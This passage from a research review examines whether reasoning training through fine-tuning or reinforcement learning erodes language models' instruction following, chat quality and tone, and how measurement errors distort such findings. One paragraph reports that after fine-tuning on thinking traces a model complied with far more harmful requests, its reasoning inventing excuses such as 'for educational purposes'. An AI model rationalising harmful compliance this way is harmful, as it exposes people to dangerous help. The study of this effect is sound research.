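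This correlation could arise simply because RL produces both small shifts and little forgetting. To rule that out, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated an "oracle" set of labels for the toy problem, always correct and as close as possible to the original network's answers. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. These results are evidence against condemning SFT in general, because forgetting depended on which answers the network learned rather than on the formula used to train it.

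### Wrong answers or the model's own answers?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same contrast but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, on seven tasks in succession. By the end, the model's scores had fallen from their best on each task by an average of 10.4 points with SFT, but only 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning that was not part of the training, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while the score after GRPO was 48.3%. A smaller test without images, on mathematics and medical questions, showed the same pattern. But the choice of RL algorithm mattered too, since training with ReMax instead of GRPO lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 35.4%.

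Shenfeld and colleagues describe the rival explanation as learning from negative examples, which are wrong answers that RL makes less likely and that SFT doesn't train on. They tested this explanation on the chemistry task with four methods that separate the two differences between the RL and SFT loss functions.

| | Uses only right answers | Also uses wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
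| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, although it doesn't train on wrong answers. SimPO, which trains on wrong answers that another model wrote, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. On this task at least, negative examples were neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving old skills.

In a version of their paper dated June 2026, Lai and colleagues emphasise selective updates instead. GRPO skips problems on which all sampled answers earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps pulling the model towards the supplied text. This explanation overlaps with the on-policy one, because reweighting a model's own answers leaves it unchanged if they are all right. One of their results is also hard to explain by selective updates. When they removed the problems that the model never solved, which should have contributed almost nothing to training,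 forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting. Its models, of up to 8 billion parameters, had all had instruction training, so they had abilities to lose. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most cases, and models trained with a plain RL method that lacks GRPO's advantage calculation forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO. SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written before training caused severe forgetting, even though it resembles the reweighting in the train example. After such training on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost by imitating a larger model.

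A likely reason for the forgetting is that the model had at most five fixed answers to each question and learned those texts rather than its whole range of good answers. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. To limit forgetting, a model therefore seems to need practice on answers it would give now, not just those it gave before training began.

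### Effects on chat

Most of these experiments measure conversation only through IFEval, if at all. Chen and colleagues added AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the tested model's replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's replies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won before and after training on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target.

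| Model | Before | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

This is the most direct support for the view that the method does the harm. Both models were trained on the same arithmetic puzzle, Countdown, and RL also improved Llama's accuracy more, by 60.4 points compared with 25.5 for SFT. A win rate of zero suggests that the SFT model had stopped giving normal replies altogether, perhaps because it treated every request as a puzzle. The test doesn't show whether a better prompt could undo this change.

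The damage also occurred without mathematics data. SFT on instruction-following examples, which should help a chatbot, reduced Llama's win rate from 41.6% to 23.5%, while RL on the same kind of task left it at 43.1%. Because a model judged the responses, these results don't establish that users would notice the same difference, but the judge's quirks alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

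### How far the evidence reaches

The KL law is less reliable outside the experiments that produced it. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, which means KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. It separated RL from SFT well but was poor at ranking different kinds of SFT. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forgot more on MMLU when it imitated its own earlier answers, even though its KL divergence was smaller (39.3 compared with 48.4). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that KL divergence in the outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RL preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier skills than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly with RL.

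RL can cause forgetting under some conditions. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with RL began to lose old behaviour when the new task was far from anything it already did. Long training may also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, on-policy RL can weaken abilities it has already strengthened, even when the set of problems never changes. Once the model solves a problem every time, that problem no longer contributes to training, and later updates can weaken the skill. Lai and colleagues credit RL's selective updates with protecting old skills, but these updates also leave those skills without practice.

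To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming tasks, final scores averaged 12.4 points below each problem's best earlier score when the answers were in their original order, and 4.3 points below when they were shuffled. Since both versions used the same answers, the difference must come from the order in which RL had produced them. Replaying earlier successes during RL also reduced the losses. The experiments concern reasoning skills, but a conversational skill that is never rewarded would seem at least as vulnerable.

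An average over many tests can hide such losses. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, applied RL in one subject at a time to Qwen3-VL models, which read both text and images and had 2 to 8 billion parameters. The overall averages stayed flat, but the score on one object-counting test fell by up to 67% of its original value while science and reasoning scores rose. They recommend also reporting the average over the few worst-affected tests. They argue that earlier work found little forgetting partly because its training tasks resembled material the models had already seen. Text-only models forgot little in their experiments, so the loss may be mainly a problem of vision. Still, it is a reason to distrust an unchanged average as evidence that warmth or tact has survived.

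It is also unclear whether these findings hold at larger scale, since most of the controlled comparisons used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, a single new task and short training runs. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B to control simulated robots, using 340 steps of RL. They found no measurable loss on nine reasoning, coding and vision benchmarks, but they didn't test conversation and had no SFT version for comparison. In the much larger DeepSeek-R1, reasoning-focused RL slightly lowered the ArenaHard score but not the IFEval score.

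## The view that many losses are errors of measurement

A model's score can fall without the model getting worse. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored less than half as high on IFEval when Huan and colleagues turned on its thinking mode, although its weights stayed the same. Supporters of the third view suspect that many reported losses have similar causes. At least six things other than reasoning training can make a loss appear in the results.

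| Source of error | How it can look like a loss |
| --- | --- |
| Training stopped too early | The model has picked up its teacher's long-windedness but hasn't yet learned when to stop. |
| Unreadable answer | The scoring program looks for "Yes" or "No", and the reply begins "Okay, let's see". |
| Truncated output | The model reaches the length limit before it gives its answer. |
| Wrong chat template | The tester marks the user's turn differently from the training data, so the model doesn't recognise a request. |
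| Wrong baseline | The tester compares the model with one that had much more chat training. |
| Biased judge | The judge prefers longer or more heavily formatted answers, whatever their content. |

The first of these is strictly an error of inference, not measurement. A model with too little training really does answer badly, and the mistake is to conclude that more training would not improve its answers.

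### A yes-or-no test with a score of 2.3%

The most suspicious numbers come from *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a yes-or-no test. The model sees a proposed answer, dialogue reply or summary, chosen at random from a true version and a made-up one, and has to say whether it contains false information. Guessing would score about 50%, but Huan and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base scored 35.7%, and 2.3% after SFT on mathematics with thinking traces.

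A model that had forgotten everything it knew would still score around 50% if it kept answering "Yes" or "No". To score 2.3% with readable answers, it would have to recognise the truth and say the opposite almost every time. It is far more likely that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of the replies:

score = share of readable replies × accuracy on those replies

If the model was only guessing, a score of 2.3% means that about 4.6% of its replies were readable. If it was right in 70% of its readable replies, about 3.3% were readable. Huan and colleagues do not describe how they extracted the answers, but both replies they published from an SFT model begin with "Okay", and one never reaches an answer.

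Such scores are common in their audit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 64.6%, while OpenThinker2-7B, which other researchers made from it by SFT, scored 0.1%. The base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9% before RL and 1.8% after it, so the problem isn't confined to SFT. Some reasoning models do avoid it, such as LIMO-32B, another SFT model, which scored 71.2%. Li and colleagues had already seen the problem in 2023, when the early chat model Alpaca scored 6.68% on the question-answering part. They suggested that the false answers looked too much like the true ones, but that would push a model's score towards 50%, not far below it.

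An unreadable answer can still be a real fault. A model that writes an essay when a user asks for one word has failed to follow the instruction. But it hasn't necessarily lost the ability to tell true statements from invented ones, which is what HaluEval is meant to measure.

HaluEval accounts for about 36% of the first SFT model's average relative loss on non-reasoning tasks. Without HaluEval, the model's Transferability Index would be about −35 instead of −41.2, and without both HaluEval and CoQA it would be about −26. Excluding these benchmarks weakens the evidence of harm from SFT but doesn't eliminate it. Most of the remaining evidence depends on IFEval and the time-related questions of MC-TACO.

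### One epoch and eight epochs

The strongest evidence that some losses come from stopping too early is from Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the model Huan and colleagues used, on 20,480 mathematics problems. For each problem, they kept one correct solution generated by Qwen3-32B with thinking on.

After one epoch of training (a single pass through the data), the model showed much of the pattern that Huan and colleagues had reported. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, while its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% and a reward model's score for its open-ended answers fell from 0.53 to 0.42. After eight epochs on the same examples, it scored 66.0% on AIME, 68.9% on IFEval and 1.42 on open-ended answers.

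Ren and colleagues ran the eight-epoch training with three random seeds. The table gives the averages, and the output length includes the thinking trace.

| Epochs | IFEval | Open-ended quality | Tokens per IFEval output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64.2 | 0.53 | 3,700 |
| 0.25 | 35.6 | −1.94 | 28,300 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | −0.30 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 58.2 | 0.53 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 6,900 |
| 4 | 65.9 | 1.32 | 4,200 |
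| 8 | 68.4 | 1.49 | 3,800 |

A researcher would report a severe loss after testing the model at a quarter of an epoch, but a small gain after testing it at eight epochs. The recovery is far too large to be chance. The 4.7-point gain over the starting point is less certain, because with 541 prompts it is only about 1.6 standard errors.

The last column suggests that during training the model first copies the length of its teacher's reasoning and only later learns to use that length. Halfway through the first epoch, it worked on a geometry problem until it ran out of tokens, repeatedly stating that its approach had failed but never changing it. After eight epochs, it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem but found the mistake when a second method gave a different result.

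Truncation probably explains part of the early collapse. The outputs averaged 28,300 tokens when the limit was 32,768, so many must have hit the limit or come close. An output that ends in the middle of its thinking trace contains no reply to score. That is a failure for the user, but it is poor evidence about whether the model could have obeyed the instruction in a finished reply.

Repetition seems to help even when the number of updates is the same. After 640 updates, eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave 63.4% on IFEval and 61.7% on AIME, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 59.8% and 48.0%. But more training isn't always better. When Ren and colleagues doubled the number of epochs and kept the updates large throughout, IFEval peaked at 63.9% and then fell to 49.5%.

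### Two laboratories, one model

Training length does not explain everything that Huan and colleagues found. Their SFT used 47,000 problems for 1.5 epochs in batches of 512, which comes to about 140 updates. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the model was 10 points below its starting IFEval score after a separate run of 80 updates, and only 2.5 points below it after 160 updates of the longer run. Huan and colleagues' first SFT model lost 27 points. The two groups used the same peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update. (With a learning rate one fifth as large, Ren and colleagues did get a score of 40.5% after one epoch.)

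On HaluEval, short training doesn't help explain the drop, because Ren and colleagues' score rose from 54.7% to 76.0% in a single epoch. The next table compares the two groups' results for the same base model and the models they made from it.

| Model | Tested by | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | IFEval | HaluEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues | 13.0 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 35.7 |
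| Qwen3-14B-Base | Ren and colleagues | 14.7 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| SFT with traces | Huan and colleagues | 52.0 | 85.0 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT with traces | Ren and colleagues | 66.0 | 95.1 | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| SFT without traces | Huan and colleagues | 16.0 | 77.2 | 41.4 | 3.3 |
| SFT without traces | Ren and colleagues | 17.0 | 82.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

The first two rows give scores for identical weights, yet the scores differ by 19 points on HaluEval and by 17 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Even the 5-point difference on IFEval is larger than the gain that Ren and colleagues got from eight epochs of training. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same laboratory measured them, and even then small changes are weak evidence.

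The results for the models trained without thinking traces are the hardest to reconcile. Both models improved slightly on AIME, by similar amounts, but one lost 28 points on IFEval and the other gained 7.5. Training length can't be the reason, because Ren and colleagues' model already scored 65.8% after one epoch. The training data did differ. Ren and colleagues used solutions written with thinking on and removed the traces, while the other study turned the teacher's thinking off. That difference seems too small to produce a 30-point gap, and scoring or prompting is a more plausible cause.

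The chat template is one possible source of measurement error. Ren and colleagues tested their models with the template they had used in training and added no system prompt (general instructions placed before the user's request). Neither group measured how much a mismatch would lower scores.

Measurement problems can also create gains. HaluEval asks for a one-word answer, but in Ren and colleagues' tests the base model produced an average of 5,300 tokens before training. After eight epochs, the average was about 700 tokens, including thinking. Some of the rise in its HaluEval score from 54.7% to 72.8% may come from the model learning to answer and stop.

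### Losses that remain

Ren and colleagues repeated the eight-epoch training on other base models, and the recovery was often incomplete.

| Base model | IFEval before | Lowest point | IFEval after | Open-ended quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 | 0.53 → 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.8 | 42.1 | 56.6 | −0.13 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 33.0 | 47.7 | −2.21 → 0.05 |
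| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 28.1 | 38.5 | −6.69 → −0.69 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 51.1 | 33.9 | 46.9 | −0.84 → 0.93 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.2 | 26.5 | 42.3 | −3.78 → −2.67 |

Open-ended quality rose for all eleven base models in the paper, but IFEval scores ended higher for only five. InternLM2.5-20B's loss of 4.2 points is about as uncertain as Qwen3-14B's gain. Granite-4.1-8B's loss of 12.9 points is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. Its score was still rising when training ended, so a longer run might have reduced the loss.

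Small models may never get past copying their teacher's wordiness. When a user asked about learning badminton, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model kept restating the basic rules, drifted to equipment and playing surfaces, and used tennis terms such as "deuce". The 14-billion-parameter model gave a focused explanation with one minor error.

The quality of the solutions matters too. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on short human-written solutions to the same problems, some of which skipped steps. IFEval fell to 52.8% and open-ended quality to −0.45, and neither recovered with more training. Mathematics performance also fell, from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH500. Training on code led to better instruction following than training on mathematics. After eight epochs on programming solutions with thinking traces, IFEval was 73.7%.

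One comparison supports the first view, that thinking traces themselves cause losses. Qwen3-14B scored 2.11 for open-ended quality when it trained on problems and final solutions without the traces, and 1.42 when the traces were included. Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B also wrote better open-ended answers and followed more instructions when they trained without traces. However, Qwen3-14B was worse at mathematics when trained this way, reaching only 17.0% on AIME.

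Safety did not recover. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of a set of harmful requests before training and 53.7% after eight epochs of training with traces, but only 23.3% after training without them. The model's thinking often produced a reason to comply, such as that the request was "for educational purposes".

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, using 640 updates for each. The SFT model scored 68.9% on IFEval, while models trained with two versions of GRPO scored 65.9% and 69.7%. This shows that SFT need not leave a model worse at following instructions than RL does. It is weak evidence against the second view, that RL preserves skills better, because the RL models learned so little mathematics. They reached only 19.7% and 17.0% on AIME, whereas Huan and colleagues' RL took the same base model to 55.7% in 140 steps. Ren and colleagues also caution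 against ranking the methods on this evidence.

### The choice of baseline

Ren and colleagues start all their experiments from base models. This suits their purpose, which is to see what SFT teaches, but the results don't show what happens to a model that can already chat. In Huan and colleagues' tests, the released Qwen3-14B scored 90.5% on IFEval with thinking off. A base model's rise from 64.2% to 68.9% is not evidence that an instruct model would stay at 90%.

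The choice of baseline can change the conclusion even for a single model. OpenThinker2-7B scores far below the instruct model its developers started from on IFEval, but level with the corresponding base model. Comparing it with the instruct model is right for a developer deciding whether to add reasoning training to a chatbot. Comparing it with the base model would suit someone asking whether it follows instructions any better than a model with no post-training.

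The baseline may also explain why two experiments with the Countdown puzzle seem to disagree. SFT on the puzzle ruined the chat replies of two instruct models in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but in Ren and colleagues' it raised Qwen3-14B-Base's open-ended quality on AlpacaEval's requests from 0.53 to 1.36. An instruct model already writes polished replies, which training can make worse, while a base model can improve just by learning to finish a reply. The experiments also used different solutions and scoring, so the baseline is only part of the explanation.

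Some losses remain even when the baseline is changed. LIMO-32B and S1.1-32B are both SFT versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and they scored about the same on AIME in Huan and colleagues' audit (56.7% and 59.0%). But on IFEval, LIMO-32B fell from the starting model's 79.1% to 75.9%, while S1.1-32B fell to 52.8%. Since the starting model and the testers were the same, the difference must come from the training or the format of the replies.

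### Judges that favour length and formatting

IFEval uses fixed rules, but open-ended answers need a judge, and judges have biases. *BiasScope* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer (or sometimes shorter) answers regardless of their quality. It also describes sentiment bias, a preference for positive or negative feeling in a text, which could lead a judge to mistake cheerfulness for quality.

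People are also biased towards longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that converse in speech, measured this bias at 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human evaluators. Replacing model judges with people would therefore reduce the bias but not remove it. Those evaluators were study participants, and the members of the public whose votes determine some chatbot rankings may be more or less biased.

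Formatting can matter as much as length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction, and warns that such bias could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. This is a problem for research on conversation, because a judge that scores a formatted list above a plain, kind paragraph will reward the stiffness that users complain about.

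The same doubt applies to Ren and colleagues' open-ended scores. Two other reward models showed similar trends, but they may share the first one's biases. Training without thinking traces lengthened Qwen3-14B's average output on these requests from 495 to 639 tokens, so some of the rise in its reward score from 0.53 to 2.11 may reflect length. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version that corrects for this, but Ren and colleagues reported the raw reward scores. A judge's bias toward longer replies will tend to hide a loss of quality if reasoning training makes replies longer, and exaggerate it if training makes them shorter.

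## Training or thinking: what makes models miss instructions

When a reasoning model uses commas after a user has asked it not to, its training may have made it worse at following instructions, or the thinking trace it has just written may have distracted it. The difference matters in practice because a user can switch thinking off, but only a developer can retrain the model. Fu and colleagues varied the training but not the thinking mode, so their before-and-after comparisons can't separate the two causes. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off tests for distraction more cleanly, because the weights don't change.

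### The same weights with thinking on and off

Senthil Kumar ran IFEval's 541 prompts on five Qwen3 models, with and without thinking. For the runs without thinking, the only change to the input was an empty thinking block after the user's request, which makes the model answer directly. The scoring program checked only the final answer, so commas in the thinking trace didn't lower the score. The last column of the table gives the change in Alibaba's own scores for the same models, published in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

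| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Prompts fixed by thinking | Prompts broken by thinking | Change in Alibaba's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 45 | 64 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 30 | 43 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 28 | 35 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 26 | 29 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 25 | 37 | +1.8 |

In Senthil Kumar's tests, all five models did worse with thinking on, but even the largest drop could be due to chance. If thinking made no difference to Qwen3-1.7B, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 64 would occur about 8% of the time. Three of four Hunyuan models from Tencent gained 1.48 to 3.33 points with thinking on, and the fourth did not change.

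Alibaba found the opposite for Qwen3, which scored higher with thinking on at all eight sizes tested. Alibaba sampled each token at random from the likely ones, while Senthil Kumar always took the most likely token. Alibaba also penalised repeated words only when thinking was off, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking either. The average effect of thinking on IFEval seems to be a few points at most, and its direction depends on the model and the settings. Scoring or truncation errors therefore probably caused most of the collapse that Huan and colleagues saw in Qwen3-14B with thinking on.

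### Planning and exact form

The averages are small, but many individual results changed, in both directions. When Senthil Kumar switched thinking on in the Qwen3 models, between 10% and 20% of prompts changed result, and the kind of instruction seemed to matter. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for planning constraints, such as "write at least 300 words", which apply to the reply as a whole. It lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points for precision constraints, such as "use no commas", which require an exact form that a single slip can break. This makes intuitive sense, since planning two poems of 150 words each can get a reply to 300 words but won't prevent a stray comma.

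However, Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, and the precision group consists of types on which thinking had consistently hurt. The split in Qwen3 therefore partly results from how the groups were chosen. The Hunyuan models are the real test, because the groups were already fixed. With thinking, all four gained on planning (10.6 to 20.1 points) and lost on precision (5.3 to 9.6 points).

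Part of the precision loss comes from longer answers, which give a model more chances to make mistakes. Among pairs of Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points, while the planning gain stayed around 4. These pairs exclude the cases where thinking changed the length most, so they can't show exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

A model can reason about an instruction and still fail to follow it. Qwen3-1.7B planned two 150-word poems, wrote a total of 247 words and added "Word count: 300". Qwen3-4B had to use the letter "i" fewer than six times. It counted five in its planned headings, then wrote an answer containing 69. Across all the Qwen3 models, how closely a trace matched a planning constraint had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Trace length was also a poor predictor, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.18, which counts against the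 idea that most IFEval failures happen because a long trace separates the answer from the instruction.

Senthil Kumar also tried to locate the effect inside the network by copying internal activations from a successful run into a failed one as the model processed the prompt. For 52% of the failed precision constraints and 31% of the failed planning constraints, at least one such copy rescued the run. This is hard to interpret because the empty thinking block comes after the prompt and these models process text from left to right, so the copied activations should have been the same as those they replaced. The rescues may only reflect tiny numerical differences between runs. If so, some of the prompts that changed result between modes would also have changed between two runs in the same mode.

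### Telling a model to reason

Prompted reasoning looks more harmful. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, mostly by telling them to write their thinking after the word "THINK" and their answer after "ANSWER". They used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose conditions depend on one another. On IFEval, 12 of the 13 models in their main table did worse when told to reason, and the median change was a loss of 5.9 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Mixtral-8x7B rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. Every model did worse on ComplexBench.

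But turning on the built-in thinking mode of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score by only 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench. A model that has never trained on thinking traces may handle them badly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise found that built-in thinking consistently helped models recall facts, whereas prompted reasoning had mixed effects. The large losses in Li and colleagues' table are therefore a poor guide to how turning on thinking affects a reasoning model.

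Li and colleagues read through the answers and found four recurring patterns:

- Reasoning helped with format and structure. Asked to repeat a request and then name a fashion company, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the request only when it reasoned first.
- It helped with unusual wording. The same model had to end a cover letter with a phone number and nothing after it. Without reasoning, it added a full stop.
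- It hurt when planning the content crowded out a simple rule. For a hotel advertisement, the model had to repeat the text of the request and use no commas. After reasoning, it also copied the sentence that asked for the repetition, which contained a comma.
- It hurt when the model added something helpful, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

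The second pattern fits the results of *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against habits from training. Qwen3 models did better on it with thinking on. But Li and colleagues' patterns only partly match Senthil Kumar's groups. Both found that reasoning helps with counting letters and hurts with avoiding commas, but they disagree about word limits and about putting a reply in quotation marks. At least one of the published failures is a scoring error. The task was to write an Italian haiku without commas, and the poem has none, but it was marked as a failure because of commas in the thinking text.

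### Attention to the instruction

To explain the failures, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. For every token of the answer they calculated:

constraint attention = sum of the weights on the instruction's tokens ÷ number of those tokens

If "no" and "commas" have weights of 0.03 and 0.05, the constraint attention is their average, 0.04. The researchers averaged this figure over the whole answer and compared direct answers with answers written after reasoning. Constraint attention was lower after reasoning in most cases, and the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse than when it had improved it.

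Some drop in attention to the instruction is expected even if the model isn't distracted, because the attention weights on all earlier tokens in each layer add up to 1, and a reasoning trace adds many more tokens to share them. A model that spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens would give each a weight of 0.01, and after a 900-token trace each would get 0.001. The measure also leaves out attention to the trace, which may restate the instruction. The larger drop in failed answers is better evidence of distraction, but it is only a correlation. The published measurements also come from models with only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

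Li and colleagues tried four remedies and compared the results with prompted reasoning. Comparing them with the same model answering directly is a harder test. The table shows how many of the 13 models improved on IFEval under each comparison.

| Remedy | Better than prompted reasoning | Better than answering directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the model corrected examples | 6 | 2 |
| Have the model check and revise its answer | 10 | 7 |
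| Let the model decide whether to reason | 9 | 1 |
| Let a separate classifier decide | 11 | 3 |

The classifier, which the researchers trained separately for each model, was the most reliable way to recover the accuracy lost to prompted reasoning. Yet ten of the 13 models would have done at least as well by always answering directly. Checking and revising improved most on direct answers, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 63.6% to 74.3%. The gain may have little to do with repairing the reasoning, because the method also gives the model a second attempt. Checking and revising made most models worse on ComplexBench, whereas letting the model decide whether to reason helped them all.

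### What the switch leaves out

Comparing a model with thinking on and off cannot show what training did to its weights, because both modes use the same weights. Suppose reasoning training lowers a model's IFEval score from 85% to 70% in both modes. The comparison would then show no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that reasoning training did no harm.

Switching thinking off does not turn a reasoning model back into an instruct model. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still partly reasons in its answers when thinking is off. According to *Thinking Inertia* (2026), the switch suppresses reasoning less well as questions become more open-ended, so it is least reliable for the requests most like conversation. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of models' gains from RL with thinking off to reasoning habits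 that carry over from thinking mode.

The opposite mistake is to compare separately trained models and blame thinking for the difference. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in research on emotional support, until a test with the switch led them to withdraw the claim (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*).

Adding guidance to the thinking trace gives a rough idea of how much distraction matters in a model whose training did harm. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that this raised the IFEval scores of five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 1.85 to 8.88 points, without retraining. The smallest gain, 1.85 points, was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which scored 11.6 points below the instruct model it came from in Fu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different scoring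 rules, and guidance may not remove every distraction, but training looks like the larger cause for this model.

### Crossing training with thinking

To separate the effects of training and thinking, researchers would test a model with and without thinking, give it reasoning training, and then repeat both tests. The scores below are invented to show how to interpret the results.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
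| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 80 | 78 |
| After reasoning training | 74 | 66 |

Here, training lowers the score by 6 points with thinking off. Thinking lowers it by 2 points before training and 8 after, so training has also made thinking more harmful. Comparing the finished model with thinking on and off would show only the 8-point drop. Comparing the original model with thinking off to the finished model with thinking on would show a 14-point drop, but not how much of it came from training and how much from thinking.

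A model without reasoning training has no thinking mode, so researchers would have to prompt it to reason, which has the problems that Li and colleagues found, or first teach it to switch thinking on and off with a small amount of training. They would also need to read the answers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports that when a small reasoning model was trained with reasoning disabled, its score on IFBench rose to 45.37%, but some of its replies were meaningless fragments that happened to satisfy the format.

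Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment on IFEval. Alibaba came part of the way by testing Qwen3-32B after three successive training stages.

| Stage completed | Thinking on | Thinking off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL on reasoning | 73.0 | not tested |
| SFT to combine the two modes | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| RL on general tasks | 85.0 | 83.2 |

Training mattered far more than the mode for this model's average score. The later training stages raised the score with thinking on by 12 points, while the scores with thinking on and off never differed by more than 1.8 points. The table has no score from before the reasoning training, so we can't tell from it whether that training did any damage. The mode did matter for some instructions. On Alibaba's own test of keeping creative writing to a set length, the finished model scored 73.5 with thinking on and 87.3 with it off.

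*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) tests a model before and after training, with thinking on and off each time, but on mathematics and code problems presented over several turns. RL with thinking off raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 0.589 to 0.669 with thinking off, and from 0.761 to 0.884 with thinking on. The benefit carried over to thinking mode, which the training had not used, and harm might carry over too. Qwen3-4B was already a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show how its original reasoning training affected it.

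The closest match is a study of how models interpret everyday words. Listeners who hear "Some boys play" usually infer that not all of them do, although the sentence would also be true if they all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that thinking made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. They also asked Qwen3-8B for an answer at different points in its reasoning. It inferred "not all" 35.8% of the time with no thinking, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end of the trace. The model could evidently make the inference but rejected it after more reasoning.

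Kou and colleagues also followed the Olmo 3 Think model through its training. Without thinking, the model inferred "not all" 75.6% of the time as a base model, 39.7% after SFT on thinking traces, and 32.1% after the final RL stage. Turning thinking on lowered the rate by 32.1 points just before the RL stage, but by only 2.6 points after it. Comparing the finished model with thinking on and off would have shown almost no difference, because training had already made its direct answers more literal.

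RL on mathematics, applied directly to the same base model, left the rate at 78.2%, which fits the view that SFT changes a model more than RL does. But in Tülu 3, an earlier family from the Allen Institute, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during preference training. In a Qwen model, it rose from 41.0% to 85.9% after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

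## Tone, warmth and natural dialogue

A model that takes "some" too literally may seem pedantic, which is a different complaint from coldness. A cold model delivers bad news bluntly or responds to a grieving person with a list of steps. If reasoning training has only changed the model's default tone, the model should become tactful when asked.

### A formula for politeness

Tact is hard to score because the kind answer and the accurate answer often differ. When a friend's cake is awful, many people settle for something like "it wasn't amazing", which is kinder than "terrible" and more accurate than "amazing".

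Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, explain such indirect answers as a compromise between three goals. The speaker wants to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to make a good impression. Each phrase the speaker could use has a utility U:

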